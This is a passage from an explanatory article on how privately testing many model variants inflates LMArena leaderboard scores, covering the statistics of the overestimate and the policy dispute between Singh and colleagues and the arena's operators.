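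Much of this disagreement is about what counts as bias. If one variant is truly better, its higher score is deserved, and publishing it gives users a better model. Only the part of the score due to lucky votes is an overestimate. In roughly even contests, a score based on N votes has a standard error of about 347/√N points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes, which matches the intervals for the identical copies. With 1,000 votes each, publishing the better of two identical copies would overestimate its score by 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would overestimate it by 22. With 3,000 votes each, the overestimate for the best of 50 would be about 14 points, close to LMArena's estimate. The overestimate can therefore be substantial after 1,000 votes and small after several thousand.

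New votes reduce the overestimate. If a published score combines 1,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 new ones, a third of the overestimate remains, or about 7 points in the example with 27 copies. For companies that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

The two sides also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew about the option. LMArena said its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues wanted a published limit, such as three variants at a time, and a ban on withholding scores.

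The operators have not adopted either proposal. The policy of April 30, 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows companies to test several variants anonymously and learn the results privately. If a company then releases a tested model, its score remains preliminary until the model has "enough fresh votes", but the policy doesn't give a number. New votes will eventually remove the luck from the winner's score, but a company that tests 27 variants still has a better chance than a company that tests one of finding a model that voters prefer.
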